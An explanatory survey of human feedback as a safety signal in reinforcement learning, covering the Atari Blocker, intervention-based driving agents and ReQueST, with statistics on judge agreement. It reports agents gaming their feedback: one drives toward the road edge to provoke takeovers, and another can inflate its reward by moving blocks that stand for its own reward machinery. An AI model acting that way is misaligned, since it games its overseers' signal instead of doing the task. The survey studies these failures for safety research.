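# Human approval and rejection as a safety signal in reinforcement learning: what small studies did and what they show

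## Approval and rejection as a safety signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Usually a programmer writes the scoring formula in advance. Safety is hard to put into a formula, so some researchers have people watch the program and approve or reject what it does, and use those judgements as the safety signal. Researchers have tried this mainly in games and simulators, often with only a few people watching.

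### A driving agent

A program that learns to drive a car in a simulator is an example of an *agent*. At each time step, the simulator gives the agent a *state*, which consists of the car's position and speed, the lanes, and the nearby vehicles and pedestrians. The agent chooses an *action*, such as braking or steering slightly left, and the simulator computes the next state. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. In most modern systems, the policy is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The sequence of states and actions in one complete drive is a *trajectory*, and any unbroken part of it, such as a three-second overtaking manoeuvre, is a *segment*.

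After each action the agent receives a number called the *reward*. For the driving agent it could be minus one for every second on the road, so a quicker trip earns a higher total. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, give travel time as an example of a reward that is easy to define. The learning algorithm runs the current policy many times, adds up the rewards along each trajectory, and makes actions that led to high totals more probable. If the reward depends only on travel time, the algorithm will favour overtaking on a blind bend as long as doing so raises the total reward in the simulator.

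### Why nobody writes the rule down

Some unsafe events are easy to penalise, such as a collision, which a simulator can detect and a programmer can give a large negative reward. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, contrast such cases with ones that call for an ethical judgement, such as whether an automated car should cut in line to reach its goal sooner. Chirra and colleagues mention aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes. A formula for these would have to take account of every vehicle and pedestrian in the scene, so it would need a lot of computation in a detailed simulator even if somebody managed to write it. People also disagree about what counts as aggressive. A simple rule such as "keep two metres from the next car" would forbid an ordinary queue at a traffic light but permit a swerve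 across a motorway with three metres to spare.

A passenger who could never state the rule for a safe overtake can often say that a particular one was unsafe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for such tasks, where people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot demonstrate it.

Trial and error brings a second difficulty. Gu and colleagues point out that an agent learning without a model of its surroundings cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. The driving agent becomes less likely to run red lights only after it has run some and been penalised. This wastes computing time in a simulator, but on a road it may injure someone. Approval and rejection do not remove this difficulty by themselves, because a person who labels recordings is judging what the agent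 has already done. Human feedback can prevent the harm only if the person blocks an action before it happens or judges behaviour that never takes place in the real world.

### Reward, cost and a limit

One way to use a safety signal is to subtract it from the reward as a penalty. For a self-driving car, the programmer must then decide how many seconds saved are worth one dangerous lane change. The policy will take risks to save time if the penalty is too small, and the car may not move at all if it is too large.

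The alternative keeps two sets of books. Beside the reward there is a *cost function*, which scores how unsafe each state or action is, and a *constraint*, a limit on the total cost that a policy may incur. In symbols, the task is to find the policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi) \quad \text{while} \quad J_C(\pi) \le c_{\max}$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the policy's average total reward per trajectory, and $J_C(\pi)$ is its average total cost per trajectory. The driving agent should finish as quickly as possible while its average number of unsafe steps per trip stays at or below $c_{\max}$. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) builds its account of the whole field on it. Many algorithms solve it by adjusting the weight on cost automatically, raising it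 while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it once the policy is back under.

The limit applies to an average, so a policy can meet it despite a very unsafe trip. If $c_{\max}$ is five unsafe steps per trip, a policy that takes no unsafe steps on 99 trips and 500 on the hundredth averages exactly five and meets the constraint.

The cost function also has to be right. Chirra and colleagues assume that the limit is known but the cost function is not, so their algorithm has to infer it from someone's approvals and rejections.

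### What a judge can report

The *judge* is the person who says whether behaviour is acceptable. A *safety label* is a verdict of safe or unsafe on an action or segment, and a *preference* is a choice between two segments. Judgements also take several other forms, and the forms differ in how much information they carry and how much work they require.

| Judgement | What the judge does | What the learning algorithm receives | What it costs the judge |
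|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an action | Vetoes an action before the agent carries it out | This action is unacceptable in this state | Unbroken attention and very fast reactions |
| Stopping a run | Ends the drive when it turns dangerous | Something around this moment is unacceptable, though not which action led to it | Watching live, with at most one decision per run |
| Labelling a segment | Marks a recorded stretch safe or unsafe | The stretch does or does not contain something unsafe | One verdict per stretch; shorter stretches mean more verdicts |
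| Drawing a reward curve | Draws a line along the recording, high where the behaviour is good and low where it is bad | A number for every time step | Close viewing, moment by moment |
| Rating | Scores a clip on a fixed scale | How good or safe the clip was, by degrees | Keeping the scale steady from the first clip to the last |
| Comparing two segments | Picks the better one | An order between the two | Watching two clips, with no scale to remember |
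| Comparing with a reason | Picks the better one and says whether safety decided it | An order, and what the order rests on | A second answer for each pair |

In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the judge enters any value between 0 and 1, such as 0.87. Earlier interfaces offered only left, right or equal.

The main constraint is the judge's time. Gu and colleagues consider human intervention and feedback too labour-intensive for complex real-world applications. Comparisons take less time, and the contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues spent three to five seconds on an average pair, or between 30 minutes and five hours per experiment. The team chose comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. For a similar reason, Chirra and colleagues prefer a safe-or-unsafe verdict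 to a number. They also instruct the judge to mark a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state, since a judge who has to decide how much danger is too much will give less consistent labels.

Very short and very long clips both have drawbacks. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, and that with very short clips people spent a while working out what was happening. *PAWS* (2026), a recent method that learns from comparisons, uses short segments because people's preferences over long trajectories are hard to obtain reliably. Safety labels add a further problem, because one unsafe second makes a whole half-minute segment unsafe, and the algorithm has to work out which second it was.

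A project also has to keep collecting human judgements as training continues. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes an agent for the table-tennis game Pong whose human feedback ended early in training. The agent later reached situations that no judge had assessed, where the predicted reward was too high. It ended up hitting the ball back and forth indefinitely, neither winning nor losing the point.

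### History: learning from comparisons

Researchers had trained agents on human ratings and rankings for years before 2017, but on much simpler problems. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to large neural networks. With 700 human comparisons, simulated robots came close to the performance of agents that received the true reward. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward formula. Each result with a human judge came from a single training run, while the results with a *simulated judge*, a program that computed its answers from the known reward, were averages of three or five runs. Newer methods continue this work. *SP3O* (2026), for example, learns from preferences between segments of behaviour without a separate *reward model*, the network that the 2017 method used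 to predict how good each state or action is.

### Unacceptable, or merely worse

A preference between two clips of a driving agent ranks them, but it doesn't show whether both are fine, both are terrible, or only the preferred one is acceptable. If the car scrapes a kerb in one clip and hits a cyclist in the other, any judge will prefer the first, even though both show a failure. If both clips are faultless, one will still be ranked lower unless the judge calls a tie.

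The mathematics has the same gap. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, the reward model gives every step of a clip a score, and the probability that a judge prefers clip A to clip B depends on the two totals:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}}$$

Training adjusts the model to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. If clip A totals 2 and clip B totals 1, the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is about 0.73, and it is the same if they total 12 and 11. Comparisons therefore determine the differences between scores but not the zero point, so Christiano and colleagues shift the predicted rewards to an average of zero. The undetermined zero point does no harm when the task is a backflip, because the algorithm only needs to know which attempts are better. But a limit $c_{\max}$ on total cost is meaningless if the same amount can be added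 to the cost of every step.

Safety labels mark the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, but they don't measure how useful or how harmful a behaviour is. A car that never leaves the driveway gets no rejections, and a scraped kerb gets the same label as an injured cyclist. Rejection can rule out behaviour, but a reward or a set of preferences is needed to determine which of the remaining behaviours is best.

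### Measuring whether judges agree

A judge's verdict reflects the judge as well as the behaviour. Gu and colleagues observe that existing methods often neglect the possibility that people misstate what is safe or that different judges hold different values. An obvious check is to show two people the same clips and count how often they agree.

That count misleads when rejections are rare. Suppose two judges each watch the same 100 clips, each rejects ten, and they agree on 88:

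| | Judge B accepts | Judge B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge A accepts** | 84 | 6 |
| **Judge A rejects** | 6 | 4 |

An agreement rate of 88% sounds high. But two people who rejected one clip in ten at random, without looking at the screen, would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the clips and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They would agree on 82% by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far real agreement gets from the chance level towards perfect agreement:

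$$\kappa = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.33$$

The table shows that the shortfall is in the clips that matter for safety, where the judges mostly disagree. At least one judge rejected 16 of the clips, and both rejected only four of those.

In a 2012 article on agreement between raters in health research, McHugh reports that Cohen would have called a kappa of 0.33 "fair", but argues that anything below 0.60 deserves little confidence. With 100 clips, the estimate is also very imprecise. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.02 to 0.69, which ranges from no agreement beyond chance to what Cohen called "substantial".

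Kappa, however, depends heavily on how common each verdict is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a case in which two examiners sorted 60 eyes into two categories and agreed on 53 of them, again 88%. Nearly all the shared verdicts fell into one category, and kappa was 0.18. When the same number of agreements was split almost evenly between the two categories, kappa was 0.77. The correction for chance also assumes that raters guess, which trained judges seldom do on every item. McHugh advises reporting the raw percentage and kappa together. This is sound advice for safety labels, because unsafe clips become rarer as an agent improves, and kappa may fall even though the judges are as careful as before.

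Kappa suits verdicts that fall into categories. For ratings on a numerical scale, researchers more often use the *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC. Ratings vary because the clips differ and because judges differ in strictness or rate inconsistently. The ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from the clips. If the true differences between clips have a variance of 4 and the judges' errors also have a variance of 4, the ICC is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, call values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and anything higher excellent. They apply these bands to the confidence interval because a single estimate can make reliability look better than it is.

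Careful judges can still produce a low ICC if the clips are nearly alike. If the same judges, with the same error variance of 4, rated clips with a true variance of 1, the ICC would drop to 0.2.

Versions of the coefficient also treat bias between judges differently. If one judge always scores two points lower than another, a "consistency" ICC ignores the gap and an "absolute agreement" ICC counts it as disagreement. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend reporting both when such a bias is present. Absolute agreement matters more for a safety threshold, because a two-point gap can put the same clip above the threshold for one judge and below it for the other.

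A person can also judge the same item differently at different times. McHugh cites a study of repeated readings of bone-density X-rays in which a single reader's reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.90. As a rule of thumb, Koo and Li suggest that a reliability study use at least three raters and 30 varied items. Even then, the result applies to other raters only if the researchers chose theirs at random from a larger group of similar people.

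## Blocking dangerous actions in Atari games

A person who watches an agent live can block an action before it is carried out. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this on agents learning to play Atari games. They wanted an agent to learn a game without a single catastrophe, even in the first hours of training. They called an action catastrophic if the person overseeing the agent considers it unacceptable under any circumstances. For example, a car that drives at walking pace while it learns is only a nuisance, but it must never hit a pedestrian. The person's decisions about what to block define what counts as a catastrophe.

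### From a person to a classifier

At each step of the game, the agent proposes an action, and the judge sees the screen and the proposed action before the game executes it. The judge lets safe actions through. If an action is catastrophic, the judge blocks it, sends a safe action to the game instead, and gives the agent a penalty in place of the reward for that step. The penalty makes the agent less likely to propose the action again, and the block prevents harm while the agent is still learning.

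A person cannot check every action over the millions of frames that such an agent needs. So the computer stores every state and proposed action together with the person's verdict, and after a few hours the researchers train a classifier, called the Blocker, on these records. The Blocker is a neural network that takes the screen image and the proposed action and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which should be high for actions the person would have blocked. Once the Blocker does well on records held back from its training, the person leaves, and the Blocker checks every action for the rest of the agent's training.

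The Blocker also had to replace the actions it stopped. Saunders and colleagues could have trained it to copy the judge's replacements, but they used simpler rules. In Pong, the Blocker always sent "up". In Space Invaders, it sent the agent's own move with the firing removed. In Road Runner, the agent chose again until the Blocker accepted its action. The Blocker always accepted the action it scored as least dangerous, so the agent always had a move.

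### Setting the threshold

The researchers still have to choose a threshold for how high the Blocker's number must be before it blocks an action. A lower threshold lets fewer dangerous actions through but blocks more harmless ones. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 60 are dangerous. With a threshold of 0.5, the Blocker might stop 55 of the dangerous actions and 20 harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.05, it might stop all 60, along with 700 harmless ones.

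Saunders and colleagues treated a missed danger as much worse than a false alarm, because a missed danger is a catastrophe, while a false alarm blocks a harmless move and penalizes the agent for it. They therefore started with a very low threshold for blocking and raised it only until the agent could learn the game, since too low a threshold would have blocked too many harmless moves.

A threshold that catches every recorded danger may still miss new ones, because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns and the Blocker then receives screens unlike those in its records. Saunders and colleagues suggested bringing the judge back for more labelling when this happens, but their experiments used a single round.

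### Three games with invented catastrophes

Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose in advance which outcomes to count as catastrophic. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle near the bottom of the screen, though doing so is harmless in the ordinary game. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level, which mostly means avoiding the Coyote that chases it.

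The researchers chose outcomes that a single move at the last moment can avert. Losing a point in Pong would not have qualified, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past. The judge therefore only had to see trouble coming, and needed no skill at the game. The choice also limits how far the results apply to driving, where some accidents are unavoidable by the time they become visible.

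William Saunders and Girish Sastry, two of the paper's authors, acted as judges. They watched for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so that they could react, and then the Blocker supervised at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. Since the judges belonged to the team that had fixed the definitions, they had little room to disagree about what counted as dangerous, and the study did not measure their agreement. In Pong, a programmer could have written the forbidden zone into the game in one line. The experiment therefore tested whether a classifier can take over a person's blocking decisions, not whether people judge danger well.

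In Space Invaders, when a judge stopped the agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, the agent learned to stay to the left of it, and for many episodes it never went under the other two. The judges would have needed an estimated 70 hours to collect examples for all three barriers. The team solved this by starting some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

### What the Blocker prevented

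Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the judge and then the Blocker in place, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. A later section covers how much a count of zero establishes statistically. Blocking did not seem to make the games harder to learn, and the blocked agents improved faster than agents that received only penalties.

In Road Runner the death rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. This fiftyfold improvement still left about 100 deaths in a million frames, and the goal was none. The dangers in Road Runner were more varied than in the other two games, so the classifier learned them less completely from the same hours of labelling. The three-page conference version by Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) reported only Pong and Space Invaders.

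The researchers also tested the Pong Blocker with agents it had not been trained on. They tried agents with different network designs, one with a different learning algorithm, and one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe, and the agents still mastered the game. A team could therefore collect the human labels once and reuse the Blocker, at least where the danger is as simple as a zone on the screen.

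### Why a penalty alone kept failing

The researchers also tested whether a large enough penalty could teach an agent to avoid danger, which would make blocking unnecessary. At first, a judge blocked the comparison agent's dangerous actions. Afterwards nobody blocked them, but the agent received a penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty was larger than the best total score the agent could earn in a game, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. In Space Invaders the learning algorithm limited every reward to plus or minus one, so the penalty could not outweigh the rewards from a good game, and the comparison is less informative.

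The comparison agent caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent without oversight, but its catastrophe rate did not appear to reach zero in any of the three games. To find out why, the researchers measured how often a blocked Pong agent still attempted the forbidden move when they switched learning and randomness on and off. Learning adjusts the network after each batch of experience, and randomness lets the agent sometimes pick an action other than the one it rates highest.

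| Learning | Choice of action | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| On | Partly random | 0.012 (0.004) |
| On | Always the top-rated action | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Off | Partly random | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Off | Always the top-rated action | 0 (0) |

Random choice cannot be the main cause of these attempts, because the agent attempted more catastrophes when it no longer chose actions at random but was still learning. The attempts became rare only when the researchers froze the network. In the normal setting, the probability that the trained agent gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3.

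The cause is *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. An agent that has learned to avoid the bottom of the screen stops going there, so its recent experience contains no penalties for doing so. Training on that experience gradually overwrites what the network learned about avoiding the area. Eventually the agent goes there again, is penalized, and relearns to stay away. In a game the agent loses points each time this happens, but on a road it would have an accident. The Blocker does not forget because its network stays fixed after the labelling phase. The researchers could not remove it once the agent seemed safe, because the agent would forget again.

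The diagnosis comes from Pong alone. Saunders and colleagues did not run the same test in Road Runner or Space Invaders.

### Mistakes in the judges' labels

An early version of the Road Runner Blocker kept deaths rare for most of training. After 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight, because the agent had reached situations that the Blocker misjudged.

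The researchers then looked for mistakes in their own labels on the Blocker's 20,000 training frames. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and trained the Blocker again. The average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

Twenty minutes for 20,000 frames is 0.06 seconds per frame, so they cannot have examined every frame. They reviewed whole episodes and picked out frames where the Blocker's output contradicted the label. This finds slips efficiently, such as a key pressed a moment too late. It is worse at finding mistakes the judges made consistently, because the Blocker would have learned them and agreed with the label.

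Saunders and colleagues did not report how many labels were wrong, and they compared only one Blocker from before the correction with one from after it, so the factor of twenty is a rough measure. The judges worked in nearly ideal conditions, with a definition their own team had written, a slow game, and a cartoon coyote as the danger, yet their errors still had a large effect on safety. Judges who work quickly, or who have to decide what "dangerous" means as they go, will probably make more errors.

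### The price of the judge's time

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how long a person must watch before the Blocker has enough examples. The total time $C$ is the product of three quantities:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time the judge needs for one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples that the classifier needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations the judge sees for each catastrophic one. In Pong the judge took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 catastrophic examples were enough:

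$$0.8 \text{ s} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900 \text{ s} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

The figure is this low because a beginner at Pong blunders into the forbidden zone all the time. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid it, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

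$$0.8 \text{ s} \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9{,}600{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 110 \text{ days}$$

That is 110 days of nonstop work, or about 333 eight-hour working days, to teach a classifier to recognise one zone on a screen. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a human needs at least about 0.1 seconds to judge each observation, and even at that speed the job would take two weeks around the clock.

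The formula implies that the better an agent already behaves, the longer a judge has to wait for something to reject, although a rare danger may be the one that most needs a reliable Blocker. Some dangers are also hard to reach. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to visit every room with a ledge it could fall from, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would need at least a year to oversee all those frames.

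The short 2018 version also estimates the labour for Space Invaders. Labelling about 40,000 frames took four hours, and the researchers calculated that supervising all 5 million training frames would have taken 125 hours. Scaling up the four hours in proportion gives 500 hours instead. The two figures would agree if the 40,000 were decisions rather than frames, because the agent acted only once every four frames. By either figure, the Blocker saved most of the labour in that game.

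Saunders and colleagues proposed several ways to reduce the human labor required. A classifier that learns from fewer examples lowers $N_{\text{cat}}$. An agent that explores aggressively at the start, while someone is there to block it, runs into more dangers early, which lowers $\rho$. The judge could also rest while the agent is in familiar situations and return when it reaches a new one. This works only if the algorithm that calls the judge back never misses a new danger, which is nearly as hard as building a perfect Blocker.

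### Agents that ask first

In *PARENTING*, Frye and Feige (2019) built an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar surroundings. The agent moves through a small grid of cells, and before each step it checks how often it has already asked for advice in similar surroundings. If it has asked $f$ times, it pauses to ask again with probability $p^f$, where $p$ is a setting between 0 and 1. After five earlier questions, it asks again 3% of the time with $p = 0.5$ and 95% of the time with $p = 0.99$. When it pauses, it proposes two actions, and the "parent" picks one, accepts either, or rejects both, in which case the agent must propose new ones.

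In one test the agent had to reach a goal without falling into water. Frye and Feige trained it from scratch 1,000 times under each of four conditions. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent drowned about 2,300 times on average before it found the best route. An agent that learned only from the parent's comparisons of recorded moves drowned 47 times. When the agent also asked the parent beforehand, the average fell to 15 deaths with $p = 0.5$ and to 0.6 with $p = 0.99$, where it asked about 49 questions. Most of the reduction came from replacing trial and error with the parent's choices, and asking beforehand prevented nearly all the remaining deaths.

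The parent in these experiments was simulated. Frye and Feige programmed it with the correct reward and a safe route, and it never made a mistake. Given the Road Runner episode, this is a generous assumption, and Frye and Feige say that more realistic tests should relax it. Their results show that the method works when the parent's answers are right.

### Taking the wheel

Other researchers let the person take control temporarily, so that the agent sees what it should have done as well as what it did wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018) tested this on a drone flying between obstacles in *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*. An expert could override the drone at any time by flipping a switch on the remote control. Each override counted as a failure and reduced the agent's reward by a fixed amount, and the agent also learned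 to copy the expert's steering in those moments. The expert prevented every collision during training, so the drone had only the overrides to learn from. Wang and colleagues report that it learned to avoid collisions almost perfectly.

In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) tested their method, HACO, in a driving simulator with a real steering wheel and pedals. HACO gives the agent no reward for driving. The agent learns to prefer the person's actions to its own wherever the person took over, to explore freely where the person did not, and to need fewer takeovers. One person supervised each experiment, and the researchers ran the main experiment three times. Training lasted 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the person was in control for about 8,300 of them. On roads it had not seen before, the trained agent reached its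 destination in 83% of attempts. The best ordinary reinforcement learning agent reached 82%, but needed a million steps.

During training the HACO agent had about 30 collisions and the ordinary agent had about 2,770. Li and colleagues describe this as two orders of magnitude, which is the right comparison for judging how much damage it takes to produce a working driver. The gap per step is much smaller, with one collision per thousand steps for HACO (30 in 30,000) and a little under three per thousand for the ordinary agent (2,770 in a million). So most of the gain came from needing fewer steps. A person with both hands on the wheel still let through about 30 collisions in 50 minutes of driving, whereas the Atari judges could slow the game down.

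Penalizing takeovers was essential. When Li and colleagues removed the penalty, the agent drove straight for the edge of the road, because that forced the person to take over and the takeover raised the agent's estimate of its own performance. In testing, with no person to take over, the agent never reached its destination. When every takeover carried the same fixed penalty, the agent learned not to move at all. Li and colleagues explain that people react late, so the penalty often fell on an action that was already correcting the mistake. They replaced the fixed penalty with one that grows with the difference between the agent's steering and the person's. They ran each of these variants only once, so the explanations are plausible but not well tested.

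The agents also learned caution from people, who usually rescue a car by slowing it down. Li and colleagues found that their agents drove slowly and gave way too often at junctions.

### Recent studies with human participants

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, tried to deal with late reactions by drawing the car's predicted path for the next second on the screen. The person takes over if the path ends in a collision or off the road. The agent then learns to prefer the person's action over its own at the current position and at the next few predicted positions. Five university students with driving licences took part. After 10,000 steps and 12 minutes of training, the agent succeeded in 76% of test drives, and people had been in control for 29% of the steps. HACO reached 11% under the same conditions, though HACO's own result of 83% came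 after three times as many steps.

Cai and colleagues also repeated the comparison with a trained driving program as the supervisor. The program took over whenever the predicted path contained a violation or the car was too slow. All seven intervention methods did better with the program than with people. Their new method reached 80% with the program after only 6,000 steps, and HACO reached 36% with the program and 11% with people. The other five gained between 4 and 10 percentage points. Some of these differences are within the variation between training runs, but all favor the program, even though the human participants were better drivers, with a 95% success rate against 83%. This is probably because the program intervenes by the same rule every time. Results with a simulated judge may therefore overestimate how well a method works with people.

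*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) examined when people intervene. Eight participants, all experienced at controlling robots remotely, supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, such as picking up and placing objects. The study recorded about 200,000 steps over 24 training runs. The researchers used a separately trained policy to estimate how far the robot was from finishing its task at each step. The quality of the robot's individual actions was nearly the same whether or not the person stepped in, but the robot had made less progress in the steps before an intervention. The participants' job was to step in when the robot was failing or getting nowhere, which may partly explain the result.

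A block in Pong marks one action as wrong in one state. If people usually respond to a whole stretch of poor behaviour, an algorithm that treats the last action before a takeover as the mistake will often pick the wrong action. The corrections were also unreliable. The researchers estimated that the robot ended up further from completing the task in 30.1% of the stretches under human control. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant and task.

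Teegavarapu and colleagues used these recordings to build a simulated judge that intervenes when progress stalls. It predicted when people would step in better than older models did, but only about one in six of the moments it flagged matched a real intervention. In a second study, four participants supervised six learning methods on two tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The new simulated judge ranked the six methods in the same order as the participants, while two other simulated judges produced different orders. A researcher who tests with only one kind of simulated judge may therefore choose the wrong method. These studies did not test safety, since the worst outcome was a dropped object in a simulator.

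*BlenDAgger* (2026) tested more people, but on a different question. The researchers recruited 15 people and kept the 14 without robotics expertise. Each participant corrected a robot in two ways, one of which was the usual full takeover, and filled in a questionnaire after each set of trials. The improved policy that participants supervised had learned from expert corrections, not their own. The study therefore measured novices' experience of correcting a robot, not how well a robot learns from novices over several rounds.

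*UniIntervene++* (2026) also hands the judge's job to a machine. It describes an intervention agent that decides when to take over from a robot, which correction to make and when to give control back, while a person remains as a safety backstop. Unlike the Blocker, the agent keeps learning alongside the policy it supervises, so it can adapt when the robot reaches new situations. The Road Runner Blocker could not do this without retraining, but the agent loses the protection against forgetting that the Blocker's fixed network provided.

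## Judging imagined behaviour in a 3D world

In the Atari study, people could judge a dangerous action only after the agent tried it in the game. ReQueST, a method from 2019, avoids this by having people judge videos of imagined behaviour generated by a learned simulator. The agent enters the real environment only after it has learned from their judgements.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method for an agent that starts without knowing how its surroundings work, what the person wants, or which states are unsafe. The name stands for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation". A query is a stretch of behaviour that the computer shows a human judge, and "synthesis" means that the computer constructs this behaviour instead of picking it from recordings.

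### From safe exploration to a planning agent

When people supply all the data, the method has seven steps:

1. People move around the real environment and keep out of danger while the computer records what appears on their screens and which controls they use.
2. A neural network called the *world model* learns from the recordings to predict the next images from the earlier images and the chosen actions. Given any sequence of actions, it produces a video of what would probably follow.
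3. The researchers feed the world model random actions. Some of the resulting videos show trouble.
4. A judge scores the videos.
5. The researchers train a reward model on the scores.
6. The computer searches for action sequences to which the reward model gives very high or very low scores, and the judge scores those videos too. The researchers can repeat this step until they trust the reward model.
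7. The agent enters the real environment and uses both models to plan.

Trajectories with a very high predicted reward expose mistakes in the reward model. If the model gives a high score to something the judge dislikes, the judge can correct the score before any agent acts on it. Trajectories with a very low predicted reward show the judge dangers. The computer can search for these on purpose because the videos are generated and nobody gets hurt, whereas a careful Atari agent gave its judge almost nothing to reject.

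The search is possible because both models are neural networks, so the computer can calculate how a small change to each action would change the total predicted reward. It shifts all the actions slightly in the desired direction and repeats. Reddy and colleagues also generated trajectories on which several reward models disagreed, and trajectories that were as novel as possible. A 2026 method described later replaces this loop of queries with comparisons in which the judge says whether safety was the reason for their choice.

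### First tests with a simulated judge

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST only with simulated judges, which labelled behaviour as good, unsafe or neutral. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) summarises the results. In one experiment, the agent had to cross a flat square to a goal while avoiding a trap near the upper right corner. It started from the lower left corner in training and from the upper right corner in the test.

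An agent that starts in the lower left and learns by acting finds the goal quickly and never goes near the trap, so judges never label the trap as unsafe. Agents that learned this way crashed in roughly 70% to 90% of test runs. ReQueST generated trajectories in and around the trap, and with enough labels its agent stopped crashing altogether and reached the goal in roughly 60% to 80% of runs.

In a car racing game, the ReQueST agent scored nearly 1,700, while the older methods stayed below 1,000. The low-reward videos showed the car leaving the road as fast as it could. The novelty videos showed it standing still, which suggests that novelty is not always worth a judge's time. Leike and Reddy report that the usefulness of each kind of query depended on the game and on how much data the judge had already labelled. They also had to balance informative videos against realistic ones, and the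 best balance differed between games.

Both worlds were simple and two-dimensional, and Leike and Reddy named three-dimensional worlds as a next step.

### Apples, a cliff edge and two red blocks

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues paid contractors to explore a 3D world and to judge imagined behaviour in it. The "real" environment was itself a computer game, so accidents in it did no harm.

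The agent receives a small first-person image and can turn and move forwards or backwards. Two apples lie in the open, and a third lies behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a switch. The agent eats an apple by getting close to it. An episode ends when the agent eats the third apple or after 900 steps, about 15 seconds.

The researchers built two versions of this game. In the *cliff edge* version, the arena has no walls, and falling off the edge is unsafe and ends the episode. In the *dangerous blocks* version, the arena has walls and two red blocks that the agent must not touch.

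The blocks represent an agent's own machinery, placed within its reach. In this version, the game signals an ordinary agent's reward through the distance between the blocks. A gap of about one metre means zero, and each extra metre adds one point, so an agent can get a high reward without eating anything by pushing the blocks apart. If it moves the block that the game uses for signalling, the game corrects the position at the next step, but if it moves the other block, the rewards stay wrong until the episode ends.

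Each version came in three sizes. The apples always lay in the same area, so the edge or the blocks were further away in a larger arena, which made it easier.

### The human data

Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each and produced about 15,000 trajectories with 10 million frames. They were told to visit every part of the arena, look at things from many angles, move in varied ways and, above all, not fall or touch a block. Eating apples was optional because the world model needed examples of everything that could happen, not only of good play. The work was dull, and some contractors stood still or walked in a straight line for much of an episode. The researchers counted idle steps and changes of direction to make sure such recordings made up little of the data.

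The judges then drew *reward sketches*. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) introduced these for robot arms in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*. A person watched a recording and drew a curve showing the robot's progress on its task, from 0 to 1. One person could score hundreds of frames a minute. Rahtz and colleagues extended the range to −1 to 1, using negative values to mark danger. Each clip had 50 steps, less than a second of play. The video moved forwards or backwards as the judge moved the mouse along the drawing area.

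On the judge's screen the scale ran from −10 to 10, and the instructions fixed most of the heights:

| What the clip shows | Height to draw |
|---|---|
| No apple in view | 0 |
| An apple far away | 2.5 |
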